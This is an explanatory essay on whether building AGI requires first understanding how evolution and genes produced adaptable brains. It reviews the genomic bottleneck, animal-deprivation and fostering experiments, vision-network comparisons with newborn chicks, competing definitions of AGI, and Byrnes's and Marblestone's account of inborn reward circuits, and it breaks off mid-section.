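# Must the biology and genetics of adaptation be understood before artificial general intelligence can be built?

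## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, though researchers have never agreed on a test for it. Some biologists and neuroscientists argue that nobody will build AGI until biology has explained how animals became intelligent. They think a brain differs from a computer in more than its material. In their view, natural selection, working on genes over hundreds of millions of years, gave animals brains that can cope with unfamiliar situations, and machines will stay limited to narrow tasks until researchers understand or repeat that process. Others, including much of the AI industry, think a learning system with enough data and computation will reach general intelligence in its own way, regardless of how brains evolved.

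### Genes, brains and networks

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as a template, usually for making a protein. In the textbook account, the cell copies the gene into RNA, then uses the RNA to make the protein. In *We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed*, Noble, Noble and Bourret describe this account in order to attack an idea that other biologists built on it, that genes control the organism. They think the organism uses its genes as tools. A genome is all of an organism's DNA, about three billion letters in humans, and it differs a little between individuals. In natural selection, carriers of a variant leave more offspring than others do, so the variant becomes more common in the next generation.

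The philosophical paper *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) distinguishes two senses of "adaptation". In evolutionary adaptation, a population changes over generations as selection weeds out the poorer solutions. An individual can also adapt by modifying itself in response to experience, and its adaptability is its capacity to cope with something new to it. An animal can have a great deal of one and little of the other. Spiders hatch ready to hunt because selection has fitted them closely to their way of life, but a spider may still be helpless when it faces a problem that none of its ancestors faced.

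An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) counts roughly N² weights, plus one threshold per unit, in a network where each of N units connects to every other. A network of a thousand units therefore has about a million adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces outputs, a rule scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Scaling means using more computation, data and weights.

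Zador warns that "learning" means different things in neuroscience and machine learning. Neuroscientists use it for a lasting change in behaviour that comes from an animal's own experience. In machine learning it covers everything that ends up in the weights, including the sort of thing an animal would have had at birth. Comparisons of how fast children and machines "learn" often go wrong because they confuse the two meanings.

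### Three claims that sound like one

People who say that AGI depends on biology may mean any of these:

- Builders must understand the biology before they can succeed.
- Builders must reproduce the biology, whether or not they understand it.
- Knowing the biology would help.

Understanding a biological process and reproducing it are separate requirements. Someone could run a vast simulation of evolving creatures, get an intelligent one, and have no idea how it worked. Conversely, builders who fully understood brains might find that much of the machinery only keeps cells alive, and could then leave it out.

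The mildest version of the claim, that biology is a good place to look for ideas, has plenty of support. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) presents the brain's variety of cells and connections as a possible source of better AI. In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) accepts that future machines may diverge from biology but still recommends drawing on nature's designs, since evolution has optimised for energy efficiency and continuous learning, which current AI lacks. This version of the claim would hold even if AGI were built without any help from neuroscience.

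Near the start of his paper, Zador suggests that more principles from neuroscience "might accelerate" progress. He ends with a much stronger claim, that to design a system that does what humans do, "we will need to build it according to the same design principles." This would constrain the finished design, but it would not require anyone to repeat the evolution that led to it. Bruiger comes closer to requiring that when he writes that an AI may get the desired autonomy and generality only as the product of "some form of selection". The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that the growth of the network is also indispensable. None of them claims that people must understand these processes first, which is the version of the claim under which AGI would have to wait for advances in biology.

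### The strong argument, step by step

Anyone who wants that conclusion needs something like the following five steps. They are open to different kinds of evidence.

1. *General intelligence is adaptability.* This is partly a decision about words, so no experiment settles it outright. A machine that did nearly all human intellectual work while staying poor at anything new would show that the two come apart, and people would then have to say which of them they had meant.

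2. *Genetic selection, acting on growing brains, produced it.* Hardly any biologist doubts that brains evolved. Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist whose views appear in The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent*, describes brains as learning machines that evolved to act on behalf of genes. The open question is how much credit selection deserves beside experience, culture and the general properties of living cells. Adaptability with no matching history of selection would count against this step. The biologist Michael Levin offers a candidate in IAI TV's *Michael Levin*, an interview about his "biobots": small living constructs, made of unmodified frog and human cells, whose behaviour neither their genomes nor their evolutionary past predicts. That is awkward for a tidy gene-centred story, but the damage is limited, because the cells themselves evolved. Bruiger raises a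 different difficulty. In stable conditions selection favours automatic, specialised behaviour, and brain tissue is costly, so selection by itself does not explain why any species became generally intelligent. Unstable conditions have to come into the explanation.

3. *Computers lack what selection produced.* "Lack" might mean that present machines do not have it. Nautilus gives Zador's case in that form: circuits primed for language help a child to learn it, whereas an AI is primed for nothing and starts from scratch. A fair comparison of machines and animals on unfamiliar problems could refute this. Or "lack" might mean that no computer could ever have it. Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, holds that the brain's signalling is too chemical, too slow and too entangled with the body to reduce to yes/no logic, though her main subject is consciousness. An article in The Conversation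 observes that a computed model of fire does not burn. True, but a computed model of a pocket calculator does add. Is adaptability more like heat or more like addition? A program that adapted as well as an animal would answer that.

4. *No other process yields it.* One counterexample is enough to sink this. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* argues that the space of viable minds probably contains traits far outside anything that evolved. That is speculation, but so is the step, and whoever asserts that no other process will work has the harder thing to show. The trouble is deciding what would count as another process. Zador remarks that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for supervised learning, the kind of training that uses labelled examples, since such training has to supply what animals get from evolution as well as what they learn. If training is a form of selection,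 then a trained AGI would leave this step standing and take away its point: the builders would have been doing the required thing all along.

5. *Nobody can build it without understanding it.* Builders who succeeded and could not explain their success would refute this. There is already partial evidence of that kind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called that OpenAI model impressive and complained in the same post of how little anyone had said about its workings. The step also sits badly with step 2, since natural selection understood nothing and yet, by hypothesis, built general intelligence. A defender can reply that selection had what Zador counts as quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, and that human builders need understanding because they cannot afford so much trial and error. That is a reasonable reply. It also turns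 the step from a claim about what is possible into a claim about cost.

Even if steps 1 to 4 all hold, they show only that builders must reproduce the biology. Only step 5 supports the claim that builders must understand it.

### Which general intelligence?

How well the argument holds up depends on what one is trying to build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight definitions in current use. It also cites a 2023 survey in which a change of wording moved AI researchers' median forecast from 2047, for "high-level machine intelligence", to 2116, for the full automation of labour.

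For the biological argument, the important distinction is between definitions of AGI based on range of performance and those based on efficiency in acquiring new skills. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme is based on range. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it, the scheme separates depth, how well a system does a given task, from breadth, how many kinds of task it can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores range as a percentage, with 100% meaning AGI, a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard theory of human mental abilities, it divides the score equally among ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its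 GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new information and retain it.

Adaptability appears in this scheme mainly under two of the ten parts, on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage. A machine could in principle score 80% with almost no adaptability, though it could never reach 100%, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that this family of definitions requires parity across the whole profile. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out motor skills, which matters for the evidence from animals. Zador wrote in 2019 that AI was far from the intelligence of a mouse, but his examples (building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher) would earn no points.

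The other family goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet measures a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it starts with), its experience (what it has encountered), and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests built on this idea, shortens it to a system that matches "the learning efficiency of humans". Chollet's measure focuses on learning because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at any particular task, so skill alone is weak evidence of how the system will handle the next one. A bright six-year-old passes Chollet's test but fails the one proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Overmann similarly holds that children have the same general intelligence as adults, with less training data.

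Step 1 of the strong argument is close to Chollet's definition. Someone who prefers a definition based on range can reject it at once, and the steps about selection then have much less to support.

Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition. If breadth alone is enough, AGI arrived years earlier. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, considers even the first large language models general, though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. If AGI requires strong performance across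 the whole range of tasks, the claim is unproven. AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on a very hard mathematics test but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and notes that some proposed dimensions of AGI had no direct test.

Astra looks much better when judged by efficiency. ARC Prize's interactive test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declines to treat this as proof of AGI, and the count covers only actions taken during the test. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser quotes, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Much of the disagreement over biology depends on whether that reading counts as experience or as a prior, comparable to what a child inherits. If it counts as experience,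 Astra is a very inefficient learner compared with any human. If it counts as a prior, Astra is about level with people on this test, and a full accounting of what each learner needed would also have to include the evolution of the child's ancestors.

### The case that learning is enough

Those who think AGI can be built without understanding biology can start from a point Zador grants, that a network with enough adjustable weights can fit any function. In principle, then, a network could respond as an intelligent person would, and the question is whether training can find the right weights. Sarma and colleagues point to regularities in how capabilities have grown with computation, which make scaling look less like a gamble. Engineers also do not have to list in advance the abilities they want. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word well takes a lot of knowledge about the world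 the words describe, so a system that masters language can go on to master everything else. Human abilities don't depend on language in this way, since patients who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. If he is right, language models are becoming general by a route that humans do not use, which is what this camp says is possible.

History also supports this view. General methods that exploit computation keep beating methods built on human insight, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson". Evolution was a slow search and only one of many possible, so it proves that general intelligence can exist without proving that there is only one way to get it.

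There are serious objections. Zador notes that larger networks generally need more data, or they fit their training examples and fail on new ones. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method does well on every possible kind of data. Any learner that works must therefore have some restrictions built in, and animals got theirs from evolution. The usual answer is that the theorem covers every conceivable world and a learner has to succeed in only one, so fairly loose restrictions may be enough. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, proposes that rodent, primate, human and cetacean intelligence differ in architecture as well as size. If so, a brain could not reach the next level just by growing larger with the same design. But this is a theoretical proposal about brains, and extending it to machines would take a further argument.

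The scaling view leaves "enough" undefined. Whenever a system falls short, a believer in scaling can answer that it has not had enough computation yet, much as a believer in selection can answer any success by calling training a kind of selection. To be testable, the scaling view must specify an amount of data and computation that people could actually obtain. It would then lose support if adaptability stalled while other abilities kept improving with scale, or if progress resumed only after engineers copied a particular mechanism from brains.

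## How much of an animal's ability is inborn?

The argument that AGI must wait for biology rests on the claim that natural selection produced animal intelligence. Experimenters can test part of this claim by removing the experience an animal would normally learn from and seeing which abilities still develop. Zador expects most of them to develop. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate, meaning that it isn't learned from experience, and that the genome holds the instructions for it.

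### Too young to have learned it

Zador begins by comparing how many labelled examples machines and children receive. Engineers used more than ten million question-and-answer pairs to train one network to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked a question every second would need nearly four months without sleep to hear that many answers, and nobody labels most of what a child sees. So children must learn to recognise things in some other way. Many machine-learning researchers assume they use unsupervised learning, in which the learner picks out regularities in raw experience without labels.

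Zador accepts that the senses supply plenty of raw experience, but he doubts that animals have enough time to learn from it. Humans stay immature for unusually long, but a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth and a colt can walk within hours. Many animals, he says, function well after a million seconds of life (not quite twelve days), a hundred thousand (a little over one day) or even fewer. He thinks even the cleverest unsupervised learning method may be too slow to explain this, in which case much of the animals' ability must be inborn.

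He also explains why selection would produce such animals. In his hypothetical example, two species perform equally well as adults, but members of species X reach 98% of adult performance at birth, while members of species Y start at 50% and need a month of learning. X will outcompete Y because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. But Y can win if learning takes it to a higher final level than X. A fruit-eating animal might evolve an inborn tendency to look for trees, but each individual still has to learn where the local groves are.

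The exception is important for AGI because selection should favor learning wherever an animal needs adaptability. Zador's selection argument therefore gives good reason to expect inborn feeding, fleeing and mating, but much less reason to expect inborn solutions to unfamiliar problems. He allows for this by describing how the genome and experience work together. For example, when rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus begin to fire at particular places, forming a map. The pups inherit the capacity to make such maps but learn the content of each one.

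Some of his cases are hard to dispute. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine, mice react defensively to a looming shape, and insects do most of what they do without practice. Burrowing is a better test because a burrow is complicated to build and a young mouse could copy its parents.

### Whose burrow does a foster pup dig?

Two closely related North American mouse species dig very different burrows. The deer mouse, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, digs one short tunnel to a nest chamber. The oldfield mouse, *Peromyscus polionotus*, digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and then a second tunnel that stops just short of the surface, through which the mouse can break out in an emergency. Its burrows in the wild are often more than a metre long.

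In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice* (2017), Metz, Bedford and colleagues swapped pups between deer mice and oldfield mice one or two days after birth. Deer mice raised 16 oldfield pups, and oldfield mice raised 18 deer mouse pups. At 19 to 31 days old, each pup spent a night alone in an enclosure with about 700 kg of damp, packed sand. None had burrowed before. Afterwards the team filled the burrows with insulating foam, and someone who did not know which mouse had dug each burrow measured the hardened casts.

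The foster parents made no detectable difference. Half of the fostered oldfield mice (8 of 16) dug escape tunnels, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own parents. No fostered deer mouse dug one. Among deer mice old enough to burrow, 4 of 14 fostered animals did so, compared with 5 of 20 raised by their own parents. Oldfield mice also completed burrows from 17 days of age and deer mice only from 27, although young deer mice are bigger and ran further on an exercise wheel.

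Metz and colleagues caution that the swap cannot rule out some influence from the mother before birth, but their hybrids largely address this concern. The hybrids had oldfield fathers and developed in the wombs of deer mice, yet they dug like oldfield mice. Of 11 hybrids, 10 made burrows as juveniles and 4 added escape tunnels, while none of 16 young deer mice did either. The team then bred hybrids back to deer mice and looked at known genetic markers. Among the offspring with an oldfield variant at one marker, 65% burrowed early, against 39% of those without it. That marker accounted for only 6 to 11% of the variation in digging, so other genes or circumstances must account for the rest. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* attributes the evolution of the complex burrow to changes at perhaps a handful of places in the genome, with separate ones for the length of the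 entrance and the presence of an escape tunnel.

The same method shows that mate choice in this genus is not entirely inborn. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice* describes an experiment in which researchers swapped pups between cotton mice and white-footed mice and later let them choose mates. Cotton mice would mate with their foster species, and so, more or less, would white-footed males, but white-footed females preferred their own species whoever had raised them. Digging and mate choice both matter greatly to a mouse's reproduction, and nobody could have known without experiments that selection had left mate choice largely to upbringing.

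### Three billion letters, a hundred trillion connections

A few stretches of DNA can evidently alter how a mouse digs. Could DNA specify a whole brain? Zador's calculation rules out the most literal way of doing it. DNA has four letters, so each letter carries 2 bits, and the three billion letters of the human genome can carry at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

which is about 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses (connections) each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. To specify where one synapse leads, the genome would have to pick out one neuron from 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A complete list of connections would therefore need

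10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The genome is about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain, even if every letter in it were used for wiring. Zador writes that the gap is "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly more than these round figures give, but a higher count of synapses per neuron would support his estimate. He calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

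A small animal's genome has ample room to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes a little over 8 bits, so a list of the worm's connections takes less than 60,000 bits, about as much as a few pages of typing. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

For a large brain, the genome has to hold rules for which kinds of neurons connect instead. A rule can be much shorter than the wiring it produces. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" will wire up a grid of a thousand neurons or a billion. Repetition shortens the instructions even further. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, consists largely of copies of one small circuit. If so, the genome needs to describe that circuit only once. Zador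 also offers a very different rule, which is to find whatever network plays the game of Go as well as possible.

He concedes more with that last example than he seems to intend, because an instruction to find the best Go player is an instruction to learn. The arithmetic shows that a genome cannot list a large brain's connections, but not whether the genome encodes finished skills in compressed form or a good learner. If anything, it limits how much can be inborn, because any detail in the brain's synapses beyond those 750 megabytes must come from chance or experience.

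Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because only general rules fit through it and general rules should work in more situations. Engineers have since tried the idea on artificial networks. His evidence is that genomes can be much larger than ours. The marbled lungfish, for example, has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. But even a genome that size would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in a human brain. Our genome would have had to compress the wiring either way, so its modest size is weak evidence that selection favored compression.

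### Raised without faces

Face recognition seems like an ability that a genome may specify. Monkeys and people both depend on it, and both have face patches, small areas in the same places on the brain's temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other things. Two experiments kept infant monkeys from seeing faces and had different results.

In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months, then showed them photographs. The monkeys preferred faces, human or monkey, and could tell individual human faces apart as well as monkey ones. Sugita then let them see the faces of only one species for a month. They were soon good at telling apart faces of that species but had marked difficulty with the other. On this account, monkeys start with a broad ability to process faces, and experience narrows it.

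For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three rhesus monkeys by hand, wearing welders' masks to keep them from seeing faces. The monkeys had toys, company and plenty to look at, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. Four others grew up normally among monkeys. By 200 days of age, brain scans showed robust face patches in the normally raised monkeys, but weak, inconsistent or no face responses in the same places in the face-deprived monkeys. After the team excluded brain tissue that responded mainly to objects, the pattern of face responses in a normally raised monkey still matched from one scan to the next, with an average correlation of 0.72. In the deprived monkeys, the correlation was 0.02.

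The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual system was normal. They had areas that responded to bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their cortex mapped the visual field normally. It also responded strongly to hands, which they had seen every day. Across 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all three deprived monkeys looked longer at the hands, while all four ordinary monkeys looked longer at the faces.

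Arcaro and colleagues rechecked Sugita's statistics and found that his deprived monkeys did prefer faces on average, but that neither this preference nor their success at telling faces apart was statistically significant. That weakens his result without reversing it, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Their own looking test also has weaknesses. Its deprived monkeys had been fed and played with by hand from birth, so they might prefer hands to faces and still prefer faces to neutral objects, which is the comparison Sugita made. The team also first showed them pictures with faces at 90 days, by which time an inborn interest could have faded from lack of use. They reply that an inborn interest which needs experience to survive is weak and hard to tell from learning. I would put it less strongly, since a bias that lasts only a few weeks could still serve its purpose in a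 normal nursery.

Evidence from younger infants does favour some early bias. *Face processing in animal models*, a review, cites tests of three-week-old rhesus monkeys raised without seeing faces. It interprets the results as a coarse inborn sense of what a face is, which experience then refines. Another review, *Face detection mechanisms*, describes a brain response to face-like patterns in human babies one to four days old. But babies of that age have already seen faces, and *The Evolution of Social Orienting* raises the possibility that they learn very fast in their first hours. Even if a coarse bias is inborn, face patches may not be. The ordinary monkeys looked at faces months before their patches appeared, so the looking may help to build the patches. Timing also seems to matter. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the deprived monkeys' face areas never reached normal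 strength, even after the animals began to see faces.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from the training images of AlexNet, an artificial object-recognition network. The network could still categorise faces and tell them apart with no significant loss, and it still developed face-selective units, though less specialised ones. So even if Sugita's monkeys could distinguish faces they had never seen, general practice at seeing objects might explain it without any inborn face circuit.

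### Sight in the hearing part of the brain

Researchers have tested whether the cortex is specialised from birth by redirecting signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets and hamsters. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how surgeons damage a midbrain area where fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for hearing. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals on to the auditory cortex.

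In a follow-up experiment, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds. The ferrets still gave the response for lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, which left them relying mainly on the new route. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so tissue that would ordinarily have handled sound was necessary for sight.

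How much visual processing the ferrets' auditory cortex did is disputed. *Against cortical reorganisation*, which describes the experiment, points out that the ferrets only had to detect a light, not judge the angle of a line, which is a typical job of visual cortex. The auditory cortex may therefore have applied its usual processing to an unusual signal. Zador could accept either reading. He notes that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, as expected if a small genome reuses the same rules. In a normal ferret, fibres from the eye grow to the visual relay through an inborn process, and that routing determines much of what each area of cortex does.

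### What a chick learns from one object

Researchers can control a newborn chick's experience much more tightly than a monkey's, because chicks can walk on their first day and need no parents. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the abilities of chicks raised with a single object: they separate it from its background, bind its colour to its shape, recognise it from new angles and behave as though it still exists when hidden. Machine-vision systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled pictures. Taken alone, this comparison seems to be strong evidence that the chicks' abilities are inborn.

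In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) asked what would happen if a machine saw only what chicks had seen in an earlier experiment by Justin Wood. Those chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone in chambers with screens for walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, the screens showed that object from a new angle on one side and an unfamiliar object on the other, and Wood recorded which one each chick stayed near. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of viewpoint, even though turning an object could change the image more than swapping it for the other one.

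The team then rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and sent a virtual agent around it with a camera on its head. They collected 80,000 small images for each of the four rearing conditions and used them to train vision transformers, which apply the network design behind language models to images. This design builds in almost no assumptions about space or objects. Training adjusted each network so that views less than a third of a second apart produced similar internal responses. The team then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its responses to tell the two objects apart. The networks did as well as the chicks or better on views that were not used to train the classifier.

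This weakens Zador's argument from time, at least for vision. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an animal that sees a new image every tenth of a second and sleeps half the time takes in about 430,000 images in its first day. Even a single object supplies a lot of data when the animal sees it from a moving head.

The comparison between the chicks and the networks is still not a fair one. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, which the chicks never had, although the team also got above-chance results from a version without labels. The networks went through their images 100 times in a fixed order, whereas a chick chooses where to look. A chick also stays near the object it has come to know, which the networks had no reason to do. That attachment comes from an inborn drive that practice at seeing would not supply. Built-in structure helped the machines, too. Convolutional networks,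 which are designed on the assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together, did 7.3% better than the team's main transformer.

One chick ability is harder to explain by learning after hatching. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that chicks kept expecting hidden objects to persist despite evidence to the contrary. A system that learned only from what it saw after hatching should have given up that expectation. Inborn knowledge, or something learned before hatching and then fixed, looks like the better explanation here.

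### Practice before birth

Animals may well learn before birth. While an animal's eyes are still developing, spontaneous waves of cell activity sweep across the retina and help shape the visual system before there is anything to see. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained vision transformers only on simulated retinal waves. They used up to 160,000 images and based the simulation's settings on recordings in chicks.

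The untrained networks had none of the organisation of a newborn's visual system. After training, their early layers responded to edges at particular angles and their later layers to shapes, and units in later layers drew on wider areas of the image. Newborn animals show the same three features. The features were clearer when the networks were trained on more waves. When the team shuffled the images so that the waves no longer moved smoothly, none of the three features appeared.

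The networks built by Pandey and colleagues show that learning from waves could produce the organisation of the visual system, but leave open how much of it a real brain gets that way. Their conclusion that genes need not be given a central role therefore goes too far. A more important objection is that the waves come from the retina, which the animal's genes build. A genome that cannot list the connections of the visual system can still specify some cells that fire in waves and a learning process that adjusts to them, so very little information has to pass through the bottleneck. The animal learns the structure, but from activity that its genes set up, so the choice between "innate" and "learned" seems a poor one.

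Something similar may happen after birth. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) trained networks on video that began grey and blurred and gradually gained colour and sharpness, as a baby's vision does. These networks recognised objects more robustly than networks with ordinary training, and they responded to a simulated sudden drop somewhat as infants do. If babies benefit in the same way, part of what they inherit is a timetable for how their vision develops.

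### Where the case for innateness holds

Zador is almost entirely right about the fixed habits of a species. The burrowing experiments are about as good as such evidence gets, and the worm shows that the wiring of a small nervous system can be largely inborn. Since most animals are small and short-lived, he may well be right that most animal behaviour is inborn.

The claim that ability is inborn is perhaps half right for perception, where animals mostly inherit a good starting point for learning. They start life with an organised visual system, nerve fibres that lead to the right places, and probably a weak attraction to faces or things like them. But face patches, the brain areas that respond most strongly to faces, don't develop unless the animal sees faces. And a general learning process given a chick's own view of the world can match the chick at recognising an object.

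Applying these findings to general intelligence is largely extrapolation. None of the experiments measured how well an animal handles a problem unlike any its ancestors faced, and Zador's own comparison of species X and Y implies that learning is most useful for such problems. Selection could still explain success on them if it made some brains unusually good at learning, but a mouse digging the same kind of tunnel as its biological father is not evidence that selection did this.

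## What did evolution change to make brains that learn well?

Researchers disagree about how evolution made some brains unusually good at learning. It may have added neurons to a design that already worked, reorganised the wiring, or given animals better goals so that they learned more useful things. All three could have happened, but each has different implications for building AGI.

Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, suspects that evolution gave brains many specific training signals, some of which operate only at certain ages. In a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, he describes modern AI as a combination of architectures (how a network's units connect), learning rules (how errors change the weights) and training signals (what counts as an error or a success). He thinks engineers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected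 training signals. A language model, for example, spends most of its training on one very simple signal, whether it predicted the next word.

### Learning and steering

Marblestone builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Like a neural network with random weights, it produces little of use at birth and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn. It produces reflexes and rewards. The rewards direct what the rest of the brain learns, as the reward function, or scoring rule, does in reinforcement learning.

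Marblestone points out that survival and reproduction would make poor rewards because they come too late. An animal that has been eaten can't learn to avoid predators. Evolution therefore supplied rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play, exploration and company. The rewards differ between species, which he thinks is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

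Some of the evidence from young animals fits this picture. A chick's urge to stay near a familiar object and an infant monkey's weak attraction to faces are small inborn biases, but they determine what the animal sees and so what it learns. Byrnes and Marblestone think a midbrain area called the superior colliculus gives the steering subsystem its own crude vision for this purpose.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

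A genome can build a reaction to spiders because our ancestors met them. It can't specify which neurons in a particular person's cortex will come to represent the word "spider", since that depends on what the person learns. Yet people do flinch when someone tells them there is a spider on their back. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a mechanism, which Marblestone also describes:

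1. An inborn detector in the brainstem responds to something small and dark that scuttles. It is crude, so a centipede may set it off and a motionless venomous spider may not.
2. The detector triggers a flinch and a negative reward. At this stage the person reacts only to the sight itself.
3. Another group of neurons, probably in or near the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch. Byrnes calls such a predictor a Thought Assessor. Its inputs come from everything the person has learned about the world, including objects, places and words.
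4. Each flinch corrects the predictor. Suppose it gave the flinch a score of 0.2 and the flinch happened, which counts as 1. The error is 0.8, and the connections from whatever inputs were active at that moment grow stronger. Inputs that don't help the prediction lose influence.
5. The concept of a spider is active at most of these moments, so it becomes a strong input. The word "spider" activates the same concept, as do cobwebs and perhaps a certain corner of the basement.
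6. The predictor's output can itself set off the inborn reaction, so the person now flinches at a sentence.

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how this could work when nobody had ever trained the brain on the sentence. Marblestone answered that the generalisation comes from the inputs. The inborn detector receives only a crude image, whereas the predictor receives abstract concepts that already link the animal, the word and the places where spiders live.

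Byrnes also proposes that when a spider appears, the brainstem forces the person's attention onto it, so that the predictor learns to flinch at thoughts of the spider. Otherwise, if the person had been daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a simple predictor would learn to flinch at thoughts of her.

The mechanism needs little genetic information because the genome has to specify only the detector, the flinch, the predictor's position and a learning rule, and experience supplies the rest. Patel compares a reward function to a single line of computer code. A thousand lines of 80 characters would take up 80 kilobytes, about 1/9,000 of the human genome's maximum capacity. The comparison is loose, since cells don't store rules as text, and Marblestone grants that building the steering subsystem's own senses takes a lot of genetic instruction. Even so, the genome has ample room for a list of rewards,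 though it is far too small to list the brain's connections.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies the same idea to goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. He suggests that a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a predictor during those hours, and that the training then stops for good. The predictor's output would then serve as a reward for staying close. This would explain why some goslings follow boots or boxes, though Byrnes says he hasn't read enough imprinting research to know whether he is right.

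A system with a few simple inborn biases can also learn something that nobody built into it, at least in a computer model. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with an inborn cue, the sight of one thing making another move, and uses it to learn what hands look like. With an inborn face detector as well, the model can then learn where people are looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

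### What the cells show

If Byrnes's division is right, the steering subsystem should contain more kinds of cell than the learning subsystem. To connect two particular neurons without learning, a genome needs some way for the growing cells to recognise each other, such as matching proteins on their surfaces. A steering subsystem full of special-purpose circuits would therefore need many kinds of cell, while a learning subsystem could use fewer, repeated over a large area.

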